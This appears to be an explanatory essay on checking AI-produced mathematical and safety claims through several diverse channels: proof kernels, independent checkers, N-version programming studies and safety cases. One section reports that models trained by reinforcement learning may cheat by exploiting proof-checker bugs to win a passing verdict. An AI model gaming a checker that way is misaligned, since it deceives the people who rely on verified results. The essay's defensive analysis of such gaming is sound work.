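# Independent and Diverse Verification of High-Impact AI Claims

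## What a verification channel is and where it can fail

A verification channel is a complete path from a claim to a verdict. It includes the exact statement being checked, the program or person that checks it, the software and hardware the check runs on, and the people who read the result. Independent and diverse verification means checking one claim through several channels that differ from each other, so that a fault in one is less likely to leave everyone with the wrong verdict.

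AI systems now produce results that nobody can read through. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model, and released roughly 17 million lines of computer code instead of a traditional proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that OpenAI had announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier. One day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that his proof was correct, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could have read the code in that time, so their confidence rested on programs and on a series of assumptions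 about those programs.

### Proof assistants, kernels and axioms

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks mechanically that every step follows from the rules of a logic. Alpöge used Lean. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are others. Here are two lines of Lean, a tiny program and a theorem about it:

```
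def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by unfold double; omega
```

The first line defines `double`, which adds a natural number to itself. In the second line, the text between `double_eq` and `:=` is the formal statement that `double n` equals 2n for every natural number n. The words after `by` tell Lean how to build the proof. `unfold double` replaces the name with its definition, and `omega` calls an automated procedure for simple arithmetic. Lean users call such procedures tactics.

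Tactics produce a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language that records the whole argument. A small program called the kernel checks that term, and this check alone determines whether Lean accepts the theorem. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. For the same reason, the result does not depend on whether a student or a language model wrote the proof.

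An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, including `propext`, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Users can declare more, and a theorem that depends on an extra axiom holds only if that axiom is sound. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be reliable. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes AI agents that write Rocq proofs about the timing of real-time software, lists the Rocq kernel, the Rocq compiler, the permitted tactics, the trusted libraries, a plug-in and the project's auditing script. A bug in any of the others might let an invalid proof through even if the kernel is sound. Some writers use the phrase for the kernel alone, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) does, which is nearly right if the only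 question is whether a proof term obeys the rules.

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes how someone can exploit such a bug to obtain a kernel-certified proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone who can prove it can prove anything. Soundness bugs are rare. They are one source of false acceptance, which is a verdict of "correct" on an incorrect claim or proof. The path that `double` takes has several other sources of false acceptance.

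### One small claim on its way to a verdict

Suppose a company announces that its program doubles any number. That is the claim in words, and "any number" is already vague.

The formal statement is more exact, and narrower. Lean's type `Nat` contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the theorem does not cover −3 or 1.5. A reader who takes it as proof of the announcement accepts a claim that nobody proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Its two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is trivially false, because `Nat` contains zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be noticed, since no proof of a false statement should compile. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. A reader can inspect the whole statement for `double` at a glance.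 But for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced that it had formalised, Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and he had met no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

An author can leave a gap in the proof with the keyword `sorry`, which tells Lean to assume a result without proving it. The file still compiles, with a warning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, because they relied on such a placeholder. The axiom list shows when a proof uses `sorry`, but someone has to check the list.

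The elaborator is the part of Lean that translates what the author typed into the core language, which the kernel then checks. If it mistranslates the statement, the kernel checks a valid proof of something else. Other software around the kernel can also mislead. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows an absurdly short "proof" with the blue check marks that normally signal success. A flaw in a low-level function for cutting up strings caused this, and Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel's soundness was not at issue.

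The kernel can fail too. Lean 4.32.2, released on 28 July 2026, repaired a soundness bug (Lean, 2026). Until then, a malicious program inside a proof file could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, because the kernel's treatment of one family of data types was incomplete.

Compilation can also introduce faults in two places. First, the kernel is itself a program that some compiler turned into machine code, and a compiler fault could change its behaviour. Second, the theorem about `double` describes its definition in Lean, while the customer runs an executable. *Trust*, a guide for Lean users, reproduces a list by the Lean developer Mario Carneiro of what comes between the definition and the executable: hand-written replacements for slow definitions, Lean's own compiler, which translates to C, and the C compiler. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer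 overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs run. Fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib, that is, feeding it masses of generated input, exposed the overflow.

All of this runs on a processor, which can return a wrong result without raising an error. Carneiro's list includes the hardware, firmware and operating system, and even cosmic rays. Formal methods can check part of the hardware design. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Lean's kernel checks the step from a specification to the chip design files, and a different kind of tool checks that the later, more detailed versions of the design are equivalent. A proof about a design does not rule out a defect in an individual manufactured chip.

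Finally, a person reads the verdict, and can misread it even if every program worked as designed. Lean's blue check marks appear beside a theorem even when a result it depends on is unfinished, so a reader who looks only at the marks may wrongly conclude that the theorem is proved. Readers can misunderstand announcements in the same way. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, by Xena's count. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "comes with Lean code" to mean that the main theorem had been checked.

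A failure at any one of these steps is enough to cause a false acceptance, provided it errs towards acceptance. Many failures do not. For example, a corrupted memory cell is more likely to make a good proof fail than to make a bad one pass. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) treats the rejection of a correct certificate as a loss of coverage, not of soundness. But making one step stronger does not fix a weakness in another, so even the best kernel cannot repair a wrong statement.

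*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from this dependence that machine checking leads to a regress, because each checker needs its own checker. It points to the Lean bugs of 2026, including the one behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and argues that the volume of machine-made proofs guarantees that most flaws will escape notice. The paper wrongly counts the language model's reasoning among the things a user must trust, since the kernel never relies on that reasoning. Its point about volume is better, because a small error rate over a very large number of proofs still yields errors, but this doesn't show that most of them will escape notice. A kernel flaw also has a remedy that a tired referee's oversight lacks, because once developers repair the kernel, anyone can run all the stored proofs through it again.

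### Proofs, computations and judgements

The available channels depend on the kind of claim. Mathematical theorems and the correctness of programs can be proved formally. Kernels, rival kernels and different proof assistants can check these proofs, as can the older channel of human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann Hypothesis, relies on human readers. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Proving a program correct is harder because someone must first write down how it should behave, and Metz notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Tests of the running program, such as the fuzzing of zlib, therefore remain useful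 after the proof is done.

Other claims report the outcome of a computation, such as that a training run on certain data produced a certain model, or that a model gave a certain answer to a prompt. The natural verification channel is to rerun the computation and compare the results. This requires the code, the data or model weights, and enough hardware, so usually only the developer can repeat a large training run. Results can also differ between machines even when both runs are done honestly, because computers round fractional numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. A successful rerun establishes only that the stated procedure gives the stated output, not that the model is good or safe.

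Claims about safety and capability rest on tests and on judgement about what the tests mean. The channels for verifying them are outside testers with their own access to the system, repeated evaluations with different software and questions, and reviewers who look for flaws. No kernel can check a claim such as "this model is safe to release". The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how thin the evidence can be even for a well-defined test such as an exam. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate the methods, including the computing power, any human involvement, or whether the results were reproducible. Competent outsiders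 could grade the written solutions but could not check how the models had produced them.

One announcement often mixes these kinds of claims. Alpöge's contains a theorem, which Lean can check, and an account of how he found it. He says he steered the research and Claude made rapid progress near the end. The Lean files are not evidence for or against that account, so people who cite the proof as a measure of what Claude can do are relying on his testimony.

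### Repeating a check and diversifying it

The Lean and Mathlib communities report that within two days of the Riemann announcement, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof file. This repetition makes a damaged download, a faulty memory chip or a careless report an unlikely explanation for the result. It does almost nothing to rule out a kernel bug, because the same program will make the same mistake every time it is given the same file.

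That required diversity, so the communities ran the exported file through Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, some of them third-party programs in different programming languages. *Trust* compares such checkers to circles in a Venn diagram. The user no longer has to trust any single checker, only that there is no soundness problem in the region where all the circles overlap. There is always some overlap, because the checkers all rely on Lean's logic and check a theorem whose statement came from the same library.

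A channel can differ from another in one respect and repeat it in others. Dozens of people on dozens of machines varied the processor but repeated the software. Other channels differ in several respects at once. In July 2026 Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain class of polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses, and credited Claude Fable with work leading to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in Isabelle, while others checked it in Lean. Isabelle has a different kernel, logic and libraries, so the Isabelle check also required writing the statement afresh. Both channels still depended on people reading the conjecture correctly. The claim is also a computation, since anyone with an algebra program can recompute the determinant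 of the map.

Even repeating a check can take more computing power than an outsider has, and borrowing it from the claimant can make the check less independent. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. His was a real outside check, but he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

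Testing the same checker more is a weak substitute for using different checkers. *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that soundness bugs generally occur in areas that lack tests because the developer never considered the error condition. It lists two other ways to reduce mistakes, independently reimplementing the checker and formally verifying it, and contributes a second checker for Lean.

### Honest mistakes and authors who optimise for acceptance

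How reliable these checks are depends on who wrote the proof. A mathematician's slip will almost never happen to produce the odd construction that triggers a kernel bug, but an author searching for anything the checker will accept may find one. The Lean reference manual bases its advice on this difference. It calls a proof attempt honest if the goal is a valid proof, however many bugs it contains, and malicious if the code is crafted to mislead the user or exploit the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

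That classification implies nothing about a model's intentions. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test, so exploiting a loophole in the checker earns the same reward as a proof. "If you give them a goal, they will cheat like crazy", the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*). *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that this can be expected in Lean because there is heavy commercial pressure to train on problems with automatic checks, and such training consistently produces models that cheat. The paper sets out a bet on the subject, which does not prove that it has happened. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes no targeted malice, but requires its design to hold even if an agent behaves "like an adversary that is rewarded for a passing verdict". People can have the same incentive when a proof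 carries prize money.

With such an author, more of the path is vulnerable. Building a Lean project runs the author's code on the checker's computer, and according to the manual, no further check means anything once a determined attacker has compromised that computer. Buzzard therefore compiled in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In the Riemann case, the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which no code in the original files could reach.

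An optimising author also weakens the case for diversity. Hindustan Times explains that using several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That reasoning is sound for honest mistakes, but an adversary can exploit a different bug in each kernel. Lean's release notes for July 2026 acknowledge that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, an independently developed checker that did not share the kernel's bug.

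## How much confidence a second channel adds

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a hundred. A second checker has the same error rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's, meaning that a mistake by one gives no information about whether the other made the same mistake. The probability that both accept an invalid proof is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. With a third such checker, the probability that all three accept it is one in a million.

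How confident a reader can be in a particular proof also depends on how common invalid proofs are. Suppose one in ten submitted proofs is invalid and the checkers accept all the valid ones. One acceptance then reduces the chance that a proof is invalid from 10% to about 0.11%, and a second reduces it to about 0.001%.

In this calculation, a proof passes only if every checker accepts it. Research on redundant software mostly studies majority voting, usually two programs out of three, because a control system often needs some output even when its programs disagree. People who check proofs can withhold a verdict until someone finds out why two checkers disagree.

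### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Engineers borrowed the practice of multiplying failure probabilities from hardware, where parts wear out separately. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, and two programmers can make the same mistake even when they work independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how this affects the combined probability of failure in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

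Imagine everyone who might write a checker from a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program errs on x. A checker by a randomly chosen author, running on a randomly chosen input, then errs with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Now choose two authors independently. On a fixed input x, each one's program errs with probability θ(x), so both err with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives E[θ²], and by the definition of variance

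E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the independent estimate. The second measures how much difficulty varies from input to input and is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the prediction is exact only if θ is constant, apart from inputs that have no chance of occurring. The estimate is therefore wrong if some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers did not copy from each other.

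Suppose 2% of invalid proofs exploit an obscure corner of the logic. For these proofs θ = 0.5, so half of all possible checkers accept them, and for the rest θ = 0. Each checker errs on 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of invalid proofs, as before. Both err on 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5%, fifty times the independent estimate of 0.01%. If one checker accepts an invalid proof, that proof must be among the 2%, so the other checker has a 50% chance of accepting it too. A second acceptance therefore only halves the 0.11% doubt the reader had after the first, whereas independent checkers would have divided it by a hundred.

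Majority voting does even worse on this example. When each program errs on half of the hard inputs, at least two of the three also err on half of them, so the vote is wrong as often as a single program. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, Eckhardt and Lee's formula would give a vote of three an error rate of 0.648 on them, higher than a single program's 0.6. Requiring every checker to accept a proof can't make accepting an invalid proof more likely than with one checker, but it rejects more valid proofs because any checker can reject a proof on its own.

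E[θ²] is an average over all the pairs of checkers that might have been written, so an actual pair may share all of its weaknesses or none. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that designers can expect some gain from diversity, but that it is hard to assess how much dependence remains in a particular system.

### Deliberately different methods

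Eckhardt and Lee's two authors come from one population and work in whatever way its members work. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two versions come from different methods. Write θ_A(x) for the chance that a program written by method A errs on x, and θ_B(x) for method B. The same reasoning gives

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

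The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be zero or negative. In the example above, suppose 2% of inputs are hard for method B too, but none of them are hard for method A. No invalid proof then gets past both checkers, which is better than independence. If a quarter of the hard inputs coincide, both checkers err on 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.125% of invalid proofs. That is a quarter of the rate for two checkers built by the same method, but 12.5 times the independent estimate.

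Littlewood and Miller say only that better-than-independent behaviour is theoretically possible. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for redundant systems more generally, under what he calls forced diversity, where the designers impose different approaches instead of hoping that separate teams will arrive at them. This is the argument for checking a result in both Lean and Isabelle, as happened with the Jacobian counterexample, instead of in two similar Lean checkers.

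Using a different method does not make up for a poor checker, however. Suppose method B yields a checker that accepts 90% of invalid proofs, whatever their kind. Its errors are independent of the first checker's, but the pair still accepts 0.9% of invalid proofs, compared with 0.5% for two checkers built by method A.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Whether difficulty varies enough to matter is an empirical question. The answer had practical consequences by the 1980s, when aircraft and railways were using N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs diverged. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed.

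*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, using fifteen mostly geometrical conditions. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, since a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program.

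Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 joint failures. By Knight and Leveson's test statistic, the excess was 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

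In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the distance between the programmers did not help. Some faults came from gaps in knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot about 180°. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch idiosyncratic errors first, leaving a disproportionate share of common ones.

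Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a small classroom exercise with too little testing and no proper development discipline. They also cited a later experiment at UCLA, their own university, in which six versions had contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults was the wrong measure, because faults that looked unrelated in their own programs had still caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA group had published no test of independence. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested for independence in an experiment with twenty programs, using a method close to the one the critics recommended,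 and had also rejected it.

The reply is convincing on the question of independence. The objection about scale is stronger, and Knight and Leveson had already conceded in the original paper that their result might not extend to other applications. They also did not claim that redundancy is useless. In their experiment, the average program failed with probability 0.0007, and the average majority vote of three programs failed with probability 0.00004, about a seventeenth as often. Multiplying the individual rates would have predicted roughly 0.000001, so a designer who relied on that calculation would have got a real improvement but overstated it by a factor of about forty.

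One critic argued that a vote goes wrong only if the faulty versions produce similar wrong outputs, since dissimilar ones show that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a missile or aircraft system that produces no answer has also failed. The criticism applies differently to proof checkers, which answer only yes or no. If two checkers wrongly accept the same proof, their answers always match and so don't reveal the error.

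### Language models as programmers and reviewers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 27 people each wrote a version of the same program, this time using AI coding agents running 23 different models. The agents worked from the original specification and were asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with a prediction of about 115.

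Most of the problems came from two of the fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

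Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for votes of three, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for N-version programming with agents. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and outvoting that program accounts for much of the gain. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, and the experiment covers only one specification.

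*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader experiment, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Changing the model is therefore a better first step toward getting different mistakes than changing the language or the prompt, though it is likely to help least on unusual inputs.

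A reviewer who shares the author's misconception will miss the error it causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. The paper applies this finding to the common practice of having one model judge another's output.

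*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The paper concludes that consensus does not bring reliability, which is true of majority voting. But the same numbers imply that a user who accepted an answer only when all fifteen models agreed would have accepted a wrong one on at most 1.6% of questions, though every disputed question would have stayed undecided.

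The size of the correlation depends on the task and on what the researchers measure. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the sets of problems they got right. For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is loose because the human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction.

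The evidence also conflicts on whether better models will help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things. An accurate model mainly misses a multiple-choice question when one wrong option is especially tempting, so other accurate models may well choose it too. A program can fail a test in many ways, and Nogueira and colleagues counted only whether two programs failed the same tests. Neither result shows how two current models would compare as reviewers of a long proof.

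Some of this shared error comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate it out. For each question in a set of hard science problems, it uses the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers would coincide anyway, then tests whether a given pair agrees more often than that. The correction helps in choosing which two models to pair, but it doesn't make their verdict more reliable, because an error that both reviewers miss goes uncaught even when they missed it only because it was hard to see.

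### An author who chooses the input

All these figures are averages over inputs that nobody chose to exploit a checker's weak points. Littlewood and colleagues call the inputs on which a program fails its failure set. In ordinary use, the failure rate is the probability that an input belongs to that set. An author who optimises for acceptance needs to find only one such input, however small the set is.

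How much a second checker helps depends on how the author searches for an invalid proof that will pass. A program that submits a million invalid proofs at random to a checker with an error rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Against two such checkers with independent errors, its chance is about one in a million. The second checker helps less against an author who understands the checkers, or who can try each one separately and learn from the results, because that author can look for one bug at a time.

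For that author, the relevant figure is q, the chance that a checker contains at least one bug the author can find and use. With more than one checker, the author needs such a bug in each. If the presence of such bugs in one checker is independent of their presence in the others, the probability is q₁ × q₂ for two checkers and q₁ × q₂ × q₃ for three. These products have the same form as those at the start of the section, but q can be far larger than p. The following table compares the results when q is 0.5 for each checker with the earlier examples.

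| Checkers that must all accept | Chance an invalid proof passes, independent errors | Chance an invalid proof passes, 2% hard inputs | Chance every checker has a usable bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.25% | 12.5% |

If q were 0.1, the last column would read 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Nobody has measured q for a proof checker, and a checker's long record of accepting only good proofs is little evidence about q if honest people wrote those proofs. People lower q by searching for bugs and repairing them.

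The product can be higher or lower than the author's chance of success. It can be too high because the author has to defeat all the checkers with one file, and the second checker may reject a construction that exploits a bug in the first. Some pairs of bugs therefore can't be used together, though others can, as in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The product can be too low because developers of different checkers are likely to find the same parts of the logic difficult, so if one checker has a bug, the other is more likely to have one too. This is the Eckhardt–Lee effect again, applied to the existence of bugs instead of to individual inputs.

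### When the calculation rests on a mistake

Any of these probabilities comes out of an argument, and the argument may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised this problem for catastrophes that scientists calculate to be very unlikely. When an expert gives the probability of an event X, they point out, the figure is really the probability of X given that the expert's argument is watertight. Call that condition A. The probability that someone deciding what to do needs is

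P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed, whether in its theory, its model of the problem or its arithmetic.

Suppose three checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting an invalid proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for this figure is flawed, perhaps because two of the checkers share a piece of code, and that in that case an invalid proof gets past all three 10% of the time. This adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, bringing the total to about one in a thousand. A fourth independent checker would reduce the one-in-a-million figure to one in a hundred million but leave the total practically unchanged. Finding out whether the checkers share code could reduce the total a good deal.

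The formula's weakness is that the two numbers in its second term are guesses, because no one can calculate the chance of an error that no one has thought of. But anyone who claims a total risk of one in a million is implicitly claiming that the second term is smaller than that too, and few arguments about software justify such confidence. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, correct arithmetic predicted about 127 joint failures from a false assumption.

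### Arguments with two legs

Engineers who certify software-based systems may add a second argument in case the first is flawed. They do this in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A two-legged case might support the same claim with both statistical testing and formal proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examine how far the ideas about diverse programs apply to such arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare a two-legged argument to a pair of programs where only one needs to work. They study an idealised case with a Bayesian belief network, a model of how uncertain statements depend on each other.

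A second channel would be useful in safety cases for AI systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) analyses part of a case about misuse for cyberattacks in which several independent claims must all hold. With ten such claims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole would be about 60%. The paper conjectures that very high confidence would be hard to reach even for the individual claims, especially those that require judgements about the future, and mentions diverse sub-arguments as a possible improvement.

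How much confidence a second channel adds depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose one channel is testing and the other is a proof, and both rely on the same written specification, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each channel also has an independent 5% chance of a flaw of its own, so either one alone is unsound with probability 9.75%. The probability that both are unsound is 5.24%, because a wrong specification undermines both. Treating the channels as independent would give 0.0975², or just under 1%. Adding more channels that rely on the same specification cannot bring the probability that all of them are unsound below 5%.

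A second channel can lower confidence even when its result is favourable. Suppose a safe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 2,000, an unsafe model gives one to one prompt in 100, and the model being tested is equally likely to be either. A grading program flags harmful answers, but there is a 10% chance that it is broken and never flags anything. One team runs 1,000 prompts and gets no flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to about 87%, because an unsafe model with a working grader would almost certainly have produced some flags. A second team then runs 10,000 new prompts with the same grader and also gets no flags. Even a safe model should have produced about five harmful answers in this second test, and a working grader would have caught them. The most likely explanation is now that the grader is broken, in which case neither test provides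 evidence about whether the model is safe, so the probability that it is safe falls back to about 51%.

Doing this calculation for a real case requires assigning probabilities to the shared assumptions. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method for calculating probabilistic confidence from the way an argument breaks its main claim into smaller ones. In the grading example, either team could first have taken the easier step of mixing in a few answers they knew to be harmful. If the grader had flagged them, that would have removed most of the doubt about the grader, but it would not have explained why so many prompts had produced no harmful answer.

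## Small proof kernels and kernels proved correct

Adding a second checker makes a false acceptance less likely. So does making a single checker more reliable, either by keeping it small enough for its developers to get right or by proving it correct. This is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. If a twenty-step proof allowed ten choices at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sequences to search, while a checker given the right sequence would examine only twenty steps.

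### Protected theorems and stored proofs

In the 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF. HOL Light and Isabelle still use its method of protecting theorems. The kernel defines a type of data, `thm`, for theorems. Other parts of the program can read theorems and pass them around, but only the kernel's own functions can create one. Here are three of those functions in HOL Light, with the types of their inputs and outputs:

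```
ASSUME : term -> thm
TRANS  : thm -> thm -> thm
EQ_MP  : thm -> thm -> thm
```

`ASSUME` takes a statement p and returns the theorem that p follows from p. `TRANS` takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns a = c. `EQ_MP` takes the theorems p = q and p and returns q. A tactic of any length has to obtain its result by calling functions like these, because the programming language rejects code that tries to make a `thm` in any other way. A tactic with a bug will either fail or validly derive a theorem other than the intended one.

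Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, quotes the LCF team's 1979 explanation that "only inferences can compute such values" in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (2012). The team also saw that, because every `thm` was a theorem by construction, LCF could discard the proofs and free the memory that large ones had been filling.

The protection depends on the programming language, so the language's compiler and runtime belong to the trusted computing base. For years OCaml, in which HOL Light is written, let programs modify strings in place, so a user could rename a constant inside a finished theorem. Discarding proofs also leaves outsiders nothing to recheck, unless the system records its steps for export.

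Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath project, which began in the late 1960s, stored the proofs. Logicians now use "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a proof assistant produce proofs that a small, separate program can check. Lean and Rocq meet it by storing proof terms, which is why several checkers could examine the Riemann proof. The Isabelle developer Makarius has asked for an independently written and maintained proof checker for Isabelle's main logic, HOL (higher-order logic), in a language implementation other than the one Isabelle runs on. He also wanted a common understanding of HOL across all the systems that use a version of it.

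### One declaration in Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel works through a file one declaration at a time. It records what it has accepted in an environment, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a map from names to declarations. A declaration has a name, a type and usually a value. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, so a theorem's type is its statement and its value is the proof. Here is a small one:

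```
theorem small : 5 ≤ 2 + 3 := Nat.le_refl 5
```

The kernel first checks that `5 ≤ 2 + 3` is a well-formed proposition. Then it infers the type of the proof. The environment lists `Nat.le_refl` with the type `∀ n : Nat, n ≤ n`, which means that every natural number is at most itself. The kernel confirms that 5 is a natural number and substitutes it for `n`, so the proof has type `5 ≤ 5`. In general, if `f` has type `∀ x : α, β` and `a` has type `α`, then `f a` has type `β` with `a` in place of `x`. Most of a proof consists of nested applications like this one.

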